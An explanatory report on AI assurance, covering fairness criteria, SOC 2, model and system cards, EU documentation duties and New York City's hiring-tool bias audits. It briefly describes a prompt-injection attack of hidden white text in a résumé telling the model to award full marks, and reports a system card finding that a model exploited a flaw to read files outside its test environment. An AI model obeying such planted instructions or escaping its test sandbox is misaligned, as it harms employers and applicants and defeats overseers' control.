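# Proving that AI systems meet requirements: why the evidence is rarely reusable, and what auditors and insurers ask for

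## What it takes to prove that an AI system meets a requirement

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence about an AI system so that other people can rely on the system with good reason. The term comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (UK government, 2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the measurements against a benchmark, and communicating the result to whoever needs it. A relying party is the customer, regulator, auditor, insurer or business partner who will act on the evidence. A company that builds or uses AI tends to have several relying parties, and it usually has to assemble the evidence again for each one. Some of the reasons are technical, but the problem often starts with the wording of the requirement.

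Some related terms have narrower meanings. An audit is an assessment against stated criteria by someone independent of the work being assessed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that it should be systematic and based on evidence. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard. Conformity assessment is the procedure a seller uses to show, before a product goes on sale, that it meets legal requirements. Practitioners don't always keep to these meanings. At an accountants' conference described in ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution used "conformity assessment" for both the testing of products and the certification of organisations. In interviews for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), firms that sell assurance told the DRCF, a forum of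 UK regulators, that nobody had settled which services count as AI assurance.

### From a principle to a decision

A principle leads to a requirement, and the requirement to a criterion. An assessor then judges whether the evidence shows that the criterion is met, and a relying party decides how to act on that judgement. An invented example shows these steps.

Suppose a firm of forty people sells a résumé-screening tool. Employers upload applications, the tool scores each one, and recruiters read only those above a cut-off. To read the applications, the tool uses a language model that the firm rents from a large AI company. The firm adds its own instructions, scoring rules and user interface. The model is the trained component, and the system is the whole product built around it. The AI company is the model's developer, the screening firm is the system's developer, and an employer that uses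 the tool is the deployer.

The firm's website promises that the tool is fair and reliable. This is a principle, and hardly anyone would object to it. A requirement is something the tool or its owner must satisfy under a law, contract, standard or insurance policy. For example, one employer's contract obliges the firm to supply a tool that does not disadvantage applicants because of their sex. The employer can sue if the firm breaches the contract, but it still cannot check whether the tool complies. To do that, it needs a criterion, which is a requirement precise enough that two competent assessors would reach the same verdict.

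Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool passes 300 of the men and 240 of the women. One assessor takes fairness to mean that the women's pass rate must be at least 80% of the men's. The women's rate is 24% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of exactly 80%, so the tool meets the requirement. Another assessor compares pass rates among qualified applicants. Recruiters have read all 2,000 applications and judged 300 men and 300 women to be qualified. The tool passed 240 of those men (80%) and 180 of those women (60%), so the second assessor fails it.

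Neither of them has made a mistake. The contract didn't specify a measure, so "fair" can't be checked. "Reliable" has the same problem. It could mean that a résumé gets the same score when someone submits it twice, that the scores agree with those of experienced recruiters, or that the service stays online. A checkable version might require that when the firm scores 500 test résumés ten times each, no more than five land on different sides of the cut-off in different runs.

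The UK government says that before anyone can run a bias audit, standards have to specify, among other things, what "bias" means in the context, which metrics will measure it, and what result would be good enough for the tool to go into use. Setting that last requirement means deciding how much bias is acceptable. No test can settle that, so someone has to choose a number and justify it.

Once the firm has a criterion, it can produce evidence: the scores, the applicants' sex, the recruiters' own readings, and a record of which version of the tool and of the model produced the results. An assessor then has to judge whether that evidence is sound, which includes checking whether the firm chose the 2,000 applications itself, whether the recruiters' readings were biased, and whether these applicants resemble the ones the employer will actually get. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute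 told the ICAEW conference that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how the deployer will use it, and that the evaluations OpenAI publishes with its models are a useful first step but very generic. Finally, the employer reads the assessor's conclusion and decides whether to rely on it and sign. If the assessor tested pass rates but the employer is worried about how the tool treats qualified women, the employer can't act on the conclusion, even if the evidence is careful and the assessor is honest.

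### Principles and promises

For several years, much of the writing on responsible AI went no further than principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, mapped the guidelines that companies, governments and research bodies had issued. They found 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016, according to a summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022). *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) separately counted 117 documents from 2015 to 2020. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what those words meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

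"Justice and fairness" is hard to audit against because it doesn't specify a measure. Each auditor would have to choose their own, which can lead to different verdicts, as it did with the screening tool. The principles can also conflict with one another, as Verma and colleagues note of openness and the protection of security and intellectual property. A firm that publishes everything about its tool is open at the expense of that protection, and lists of principles seldom say which should take priority.

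*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight public commitments they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found that the text gave them no way to decide whether a company had done enough, so they broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the commitments' own words, such as whether the company "takes steps to advance privacy". The scorers still disagreed and had to work out more specific tests as they went along. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

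These figures are weaker evidence of companies' conduct than they seem, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. A zero means that an outsider could find no adequate evidence of a practice, though for a relying party that is much the same as the practice being absent.

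Later promises have fared no better. Twenty companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that their vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that no standardised external audit for such frameworks existed as of February 2026.

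A company can also withdraw a clear promise. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their systems came near specified danger thresholds. Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, but less so about the finding on pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old texts with the new. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) suggests competition as an explanation, since once one laboratory lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow.

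The newest commitments have the same weakness. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government had announced no means of enforcing it. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

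Whether a requirement can be enforced is separate from whether it can be checked. The employer's contract clause about sex discrimination is enforceable, but assessors may disagree about whether the firm has met it. A promise to publish a safety framework is easy to check, but nobody can compel a company to keep it. A party relying on a requirement generally needs it to be both enforceable and checkable.

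### Who asks the screening firm for proof

The screening firm cannot choose one criterion and be done, because the people who ask want to decide different things.

| Who asks | What they have to decide | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| An employer | Whether to buy the tool and put its applicants through it | Results on applicants like its own |
| A regulator | Whether the tool may be on the market, or has broken the law | Tests and documents that follow the legal text |
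| The employer's auditor | Whether the employer has its suppliers under control | Records of who checked what, and when |
| An insurer | Whether to cover losses from the tool, and at what price | How often it fails and what a failure costs |
| A software company that wants to resell the tool | Whether to put its own name next to it | Security evidence and a promise to pay if someone sues |

The insurer is in an especially weak position because it knows less about the tool than the firm seeking cover. At the ICAEW conference, Mark Cankett of Deloitte included people subject to an AI system's outputs among those who need reassurance about it, but a job applicant seldom has any way to ask for it. The assurance providers that the DRCF interviewed named reputation as the first reason companies pay for assurance, and said that laws such as the EU AI Act were becoming a more important one.

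Suppose the firm has paid for a good fairness test. The evidence is reusable if more than one party can rely on it, or if it stays valid after a change, without anyone redoing the work. Evidence can be reusable in four ways, and being reusable in one way does not make it reusable in another.

Reuse across relying parties means that the employer, the insurer and the reseller all accept the same test. Reuse across versions means that the test still counts after the firm rewrites its instructions or the AI company replaces the underlying model. Reuse across settings means that a test run on a bank's graduate applicants also counts when a hospital uses the same tool to hire porters, even though the résumés are very different. Reuse across legal regimes means that a test that satisfies New York City also satisfies the European Union, which it may or may not do even for the same tool, version and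 kind of applicant.

### The SOC 2 report as a benchmark

In information security, different parties can already rely on the same evidence. A company that stores other companies' data can pay for one examination, called SOC 2, and send the report to three hundred customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. The screening firm would probably need this examination too, since it holds thousands of people's employment histories.

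The company's management first writes a description of the system that covers what the service does and which controls protect it. A control is a safeguard or routine, such as closing a departing employee's account within a day. Management also signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls work. An independent accountant then examines both. To test the rule about departing employees, the accountant might pick a sample from a list of everyone who left during the period and compare their leaving dates with the dates their accounts closed. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the finished report contains the description, the assertion, the accountant's opinion, and each test with its result.

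This is the type 2 report, which covers at least three months and typically six to twelve, according to arc42. In the cheaper type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion only on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed, not on whether the controls worked in operation.

The accountant judges the controls against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A company doesn't have to choose all five categories. A common set of criteria covers security, and each of the other four categories adds its own. An AICPA committee wrote the criteria after asking for public comment, and the profession's rules define criteria from such a committee as suitable, so the accountant and client don't have to argue about what to measure.

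This probably explains much of why one report serves so many customers. The vendor did not write the criteria. The report covers the same thing for every customer, since the same staff and access rules protect all three hundred customers' data. A cautious customer can skip the opinion and read the individual tests. Finally, a licensed accountant has signed the report, and accountants who sign carelessly risk their licence and a lawsuit. The signature matters more than the format. The audit firm Linford & Co, in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, describes reading a vendor's "SOC 2" with a client and realising a few pages in that it had a system description, a list of controls and a management assertion, but no accountant's opinion, because the vendor had put it together itself.

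SOC 2 also works fairly well for software that changes. Some of its criteria cover change management, so the accountant examines how the company approves and makes changes, and a software update during the period does not by itself invalidate the opinion.

However, the accountant attests only that controls were suitable and operated well enough to give reasonable assurance. Things may still have gone wrong, and a company can suffer a break-in the week after a clean opinion. The standard is also partly the company's own, because the accountant asks whether the controls let the company meet its commitments to customers. For availability, the AICPA explicitly sets no minimum level of performance. The "processing integrity" category, which sounds like the natural one for an AI tool, covers complete and accurate processing, but "accurate" here means accurate enough for the company's objectives.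 If the screening firm has promised only that every résumé will get a score within a minute, an employer could not learn from a clean opinion whether the scores are any good.

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who understand the system and its risks, such as customers, prospective customers, business partners and informed regulators. Accountants generally do not use the SOC 2 criteria to report on compliance with laws, so SOC 2 mostly avoids the problem of different legal regimes.

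### What AI systems lack

AI assurance has no equivalent of the AICPA's list. Verma and colleagues describe a shortage of standard metrics, and audit frameworks that differ in scope and method. The UK government warns that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Most of the providers that spoke to the DRCF wanted standards that everyone accepts, though some thought a general AI standard would help less than one for each use, because the risks of hiring tools and medical tools differ so much. A list written for each use would make evidence more precise but harder to reuse in other settings, a trade-off that seems hard to avoid.

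One response is to copy SOC 2 and examine the organisation's controls instead of the system's results. McGarr said his institution already certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Such a certificate could show that the screening firm has a procedure for testing fairness, but the employer wants to know whether qualified women get through. Good controls are weaker evidence of good results here than in security, because security specialists have a fair idea of which controls keep intruders out, while nobody has a comparably settled list of controls that make a hiring tool fair.

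The system being examined can also change. The screening firm can manage its own changes carefully and still find that the AI company has updated the model and the scores have moved. Under SOC 2, when a company depends on another firm's service, management may include that firm's controls in the description or carve them out. A carve-out is tolerable when the supplier provides, say, a data centre, but if the screening firm carves out the language model, it has removed the component that reads the résumés. Gazula, in *Demystifying the AI Assurance Landscape*, argues more generally that a snapshot of compliance is not enough for systems that keep changing, and that assessment has to be continuous. That is probably right, but it also suggests that evidence about one version will not last.

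The DRCF's interviewees also had trouble getting access to their clients' systems and data, especially when a third party had built the AI. Some placed their own staff inside the client's team, and others had clients write the assessor's access into purchasing contracts. A firm of forty people is unlikely to get such a clause from one of the largest AI companies. Its auditor can still send the model thousands of résumés and study the scores, which is enough to test the pass-rate criterion. But the auditor cannot inspect the training data to find out why the scores differ, or whether they will differ for a group that the test left out.

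The last difficulty is finding qualified, independent assessors. The DRCF heard that few people combine knowledge of machine learning, security and the subject at hand, and that small providers lack staff while large ones can lack specialists in areas such as automated recruitment. Cankett contrasted this with finance, which has had more than 200 years to develop consistent methods of assurance. He also thought accountants could apply much of their existing practice to AI, including their rules on independence and conflicts of interest. Verma and colleagues find that AI auditing largely lacks such rules, as well as legal protection for auditors whom a developer might sue. Lawmakers have only begun to decide who is qualified to audit. Until they do, an employer that receives a fairness audit from an unfamiliar company has to assess the auditor before it can assess the tool, and the next employer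 has to repeat that work.

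## Model cards and system cards: documentation written by the developer

The screening firm can't inspect the language model it rents, but it can download a long document about the model for free. Documentation is the cheapest evidence in AI assurance because the developer writes it once and anyone can read it. The developer also decides most of what the documentation includes.

### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

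The idea came partly from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for the datasets that AI developers use. A datasheet records what the data contain and how and why they were collected and processed, according to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024). The original template also has questions about suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. An employer could use a datasheet for the screening firm's 2,000 test applications to find out who had judged which applicants were qualified.

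*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page document with nine sections to accompany a trained model. The paper includes a completed example for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What the developer fills in | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training method, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
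| Intended use | Uses and users in mind, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles and similar fun; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that could affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Tested age and gender; skin type, camera and lighting may matter too |
| Metrics | Measures of error, cut-offs, uncertainty | Four error rates at a cut-off of 0.5 |
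| Evaluation data | Test datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | The same details, or at least a breakdown by group if the data are confidential | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them | The faces belong to public figures |
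| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests needed | No information on race or skin type |

Mitchell and colleagues put the most emphasis on breaking results down by group. One overall accuracy figure would have hidden two problems with the smile detector. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. It also missed more real smiles among men overall than among women.

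"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also gives the example of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated them more evenly. Someone who had read only the first card would have been wrong about version 5, so the paper recommends a new card with every release.

IBM researchers proposed FactSheets in the same year. They modeled them on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states, on its own responsibility, that a product meets a particular standard. A FactSheet covers the purpose, performance, safety, security and origins of a whole AI service, which may combine several models, so it suits something like the screening tool better than a model card does. A toaster maker can declare conformity with a standard that specifies the tests and the pass marks, but AI services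 had hardly any such standards. A customer could learn from a FactSheet what the supplier had measured, but not whether the result was good enough.

The term "system card" came into use a few years later. Meta used it in 2022 for an account of how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Leading developers now use the name for the long safety reports that accompany new models. These reports have no fixed template. The name can mislead a business customer, because most of the tests concern the model, not the product the customer will build around it.

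### How much developers disclose

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish a model, with or without a card. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards from the site. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and most often neglected environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. An employer considering a hiring tool would most need the sections on limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had lacked them and found a moderate increase in downloads, so developers may benefit from writing such cards.

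Academic researchers have scored large developers in the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects.

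Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled six more from public sources, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. It probably helped that the researchers, unlike the scorers of the White House commitments, had specified in advance what would count as a disclosure. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

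The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources behind their models. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved the test questions or had seen them before.

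The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The latest fall, of 17 points, is a poor measure of how much less companies disclose, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter, and the group of companies also changed. They interpret the fall as a decline in transparency, and some of it is. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it had used for training, but it didn't in 2025.

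The index measures only disclosure. IBM's score of 95 means that a customer would have more information for checking whether its model would treat job applicants fairly, but it doesn't mean that the model would do so.

### What the screening firm can learn from a system card

Suppose the firm rents Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. It also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards and is available only to vetted customers.

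Some of this is useful to the firm. A dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in white text for the model to award full marks, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 resists prompt injection better than any earlier Anthropic model on an outside benchmark, and gives separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. Scoring résumés is a different task, so the firm can't estimate from these results how often the attack would work on its own tool, but it has a reason to prefer this model to an older Claude. Anthropic also warns that output quality varies by language, so the firm knows to test Spanish résumés separately.

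The firm learns much less about fairness. The contents list has three headings under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity, and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The last consists of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Many don't include enough information to answer, and a biased model tends to pick the stereotype when it should reply that it can't tell. A model could do well on this benchmark and still give lower scores to résumés with career gaps, which would affect more women than men.

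Anthropic ran its standard safety tests, including those for bias, on Mythos 5.1, but the firm would be renting Fable 5.1. That probably matters little here, since the two models share their weights and their safeguards differ mainly on biology and cybersecurity. The firm's own instructions and cut-off matter far more. According to the card, for example, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where it runs with standing safety instructions, than without them.

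In the earlier example, the women's pass rate was 80% of the men's. Suppose the firm raises the cut-off, and the tool passes 150 of the 1,000 men and 100 of the 1,000 women. The ratio falls to 67%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic couldn't have reported either figure, because neither is a property of its model.

The training data are no easier to assess. Anthropic describes them as a proprietary mix of public web content, public and private datasets, and data that other models generated. The firm can't tell from this description whether the data include past hiring decisions.

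It also has to take most of the results on trust, because Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. There is some reason to believe them, because Anthropic discloses results that a company interested only in advertising would have left out. It reports that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that during external testing the model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment. But Anthropic's candour about the tests it ran doesn't help with hiring, because the card doesn't include a hiring test.

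### What EU law obliges the developer to pass on

If the screening firm sells its tool in the EU, the law requires the developer to give it some documentation. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market to provide documentation to businesses that build on those models, with an exemption for some open-source models. The documentation must give these businesses a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, which for a hiring tool include the rules for high-risk systems.

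An annex to the Act sets the minimum content of this documentation. The developer must state the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable uses, the release date and the licence. It must also give technical details, including the architecture, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed for integration. For the data, the developer must describe their type and origin and how it curated them.

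The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a template called the Model Documentation Form. It has fields for general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. Each field is marked with its intended recipients, who can include the EU's AI Office, national authorities and businesses that build on the model. Much of the form is for regulators, who receive it only on request. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter agree to keep the form current and retain old versions for ten years. If a business building on the model needs more information to understand it or comply with the Act, the developer should normally supply it within 14 days.

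Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code, and it names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area, so a firm seeking documentation at least knows whom to ask. Verma and colleagues argue that rules for creating and updating AI documentation are less clear and less rigorously enforced than those in healthcare. The form should help make the rules clearer. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the code scored slightly higher on their index than other companies, though more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

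However, the minimum list for businesses doesn't include test results. Developers must document their methods for detecting bias in the training data, but that item is only on the regulators' list. The firm could argue that it needs more information to understand the model's limitations, and the general duty may support that argument. Even then, the Act doesn't specify a measure of fairness for the developer to report. The firm could receive every required document and still not know how the model scores women's résumés.

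### Comparing cards and keeping them current

The firm can't easily use system cards to compare models before it pays for one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, on a test that OpenAI devised. The firm can't compare that figure with Anthropic's because the attacks differ. Both companies also report results on outside tests, which would be a better basis for comparison if both used the same version of each test in the same way. OpenAI also warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, datasets and grading methods have changed.

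Mitchell and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever creates it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they wanted outside audits as well.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a company which documents its model's limitations shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors where it is weak, a risk that a rival can avoid by publishing little. Readers give the honest company limited credit, since nobody has verified what it wrote. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are arguing for independent certification, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of developer-written documentation, but the incentive they describe is plausible. The index scores fit their account only partly. The big developers cluster in the middle, as one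 would expect if they wanted to avoid embarrassment and saw no commercial benefit in disclosing more. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests that disclosure can be profitable when customers ask for it.

The documents also go out of date quickly. By 29 September OpenAI had revised the Astra card on three dates, once to correct health results that a misconfigured test had distorted. The change log is good practice, but a buyer who had copied the original figures would have had the wrong ones. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on bias and related tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, but a firm that has been using Fable would need a comparison with Fable.

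Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it costs less and produces output up to 30% faster, so the screening firm has good reason to switch. If it does, it will have to rerun its 2,000 test applications, because it can't tell from either model's documentation whether the same women would still get through.

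## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

An employer in New York City that uses the screening firm's tool may have to publish how many men and women the tool lets through, which a system card doesn't include. Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers in the city to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. It took effect on 5 July 2023, and *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law to set up third-party audits of machine-learning systems. The city chose a measure of fairness that both of the assessors who disagreed about the screening tool would have to calculate, but it did not set a pass mark.

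### What the law requires

The law applies to software that scores, classifies, ranks or recommends people for a job or promotion, if it uses machine learning or a similar technique and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that last condition to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

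An employer whose recruiters never open a résumé below the tool's cut-off score probably meets this definition. An employer that uses the same tool but has its recruiters read every résumé and treat the score as one factor among several probably doesn't need an audit. Each employer decides for itself which description fits, and applicants have no way to check.

The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that sell the tools. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. (Whether a vendor can be liable for discrimination is at issue in a separate lawsuit, Mobley v. Workday.)

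The employer first needs an independent auditor. The auditor can't be anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or who has a direct financial interest in either. The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the date it began using the tool. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

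Candidates who live in the city must get notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, though the law doesn't make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per job posting or per applicant.

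### Selection rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer moves forward after using the tool. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier example, the screening tool passed 24% of the women and 30% of the men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.80 and the men's is 1.00. The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission.

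If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead, which is the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer reads only the top 200 résumés, and 130 come from men and 70 from women, the ratio among those who get through is 0.54. The audit firm Holistic AI warned in a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page that some distributions of scores could make the metric misleading, but the final rule kept the median.

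The formula comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, which also include a threshold. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and the ratio doesn't by itself show whether an employer has discriminated illegally. Local Law 144 has no threshold. In one of the city's own examples of a properly conducted audit, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores "culture fit". An employer that published that figure would have met its duty to publish, and Local Law 144 would not stop it from using the tool.

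The federal four-fifths rule still matters in practice. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, and nine described the rule as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients.

### Why one vendor audit can't serve every employer

When two employers use the same hiring tool, the cheapest arrangement would be for the screening firm to commission one audit and give it to every customer.

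| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Employer 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 120 of 300 (40%) | 70 of 300 (23%) | 0.58 |

The pooled ratio is much worse than the ratio for either employer. Employer 2 is far more selective than employer 1, and two thirds of the women applied to employer 2, while two thirds of the men applied to employer 1. The pooled ratio therefore reflects where people applied as well as how the tool treated them.

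Pooling can also make results look better than they are. If all four selection rates stay the same, but employer 1 gets 100 men and 200 women while employer 2 gets 200 men and 100 women, together they select 90 of 300 men (30%) and 95 of 300 women (32%). The women's pooled ratio is 1.00, although both employers selected women at a lower rate than men.

The city lets an employer rely on a pooled audit, which uses other employers' data, only if the employer has given the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain how they were obtained. In one of the city's examples, an employer has plenty of data from three years of using a tool. It can't use test data, but it can choose between an audit of its own results and a pooled audit to which it has contributed data. In the second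 version of the example, employer 2 could lawfully publish the pooled 1.00 without disclosing its own 0.75.

This lets several parties legally rely on the same audit, even if it isn't informative for each of them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, and often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained many identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis.

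Audits can be reused across versions in much the same way, because an audit lasts a year and the city's rule doesn't require a new one when the vendor changes the tool. If the screening firm switches to a new language model in the second month, its customers can keep the old audit on their websites for about ten more months. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare reports from 2023 and 2024, but the reports lacked version numbers, so they couldn't tell whether a different result meant the tool had changed.

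### How many audits employers published

Few reports appeared at first. Wright and colleagues found 19 within a month of the law taking effect, 14 from employers and five from vendors, though vendors had no duty to publish. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also gives a count of 19, but for the first six months.

For their main study, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not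 represent employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

The study can't show whether the 95% of employers without a report were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

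The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

Employers have a good reason not to publish their audit results. The impact ratio is one of the few pieces of AI evidence that can easily be reused under another legal regime, because the city borrowed the federal formula. A low ratio on an employer's website could therefore help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. No safe harbour protects employers that publish, so a lawyer might reasonably advise that the city's fines are the smaller risk.

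### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger collection, with 116 audits in 44 reports from 11 auditors. They found reports for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%, so this result conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to.

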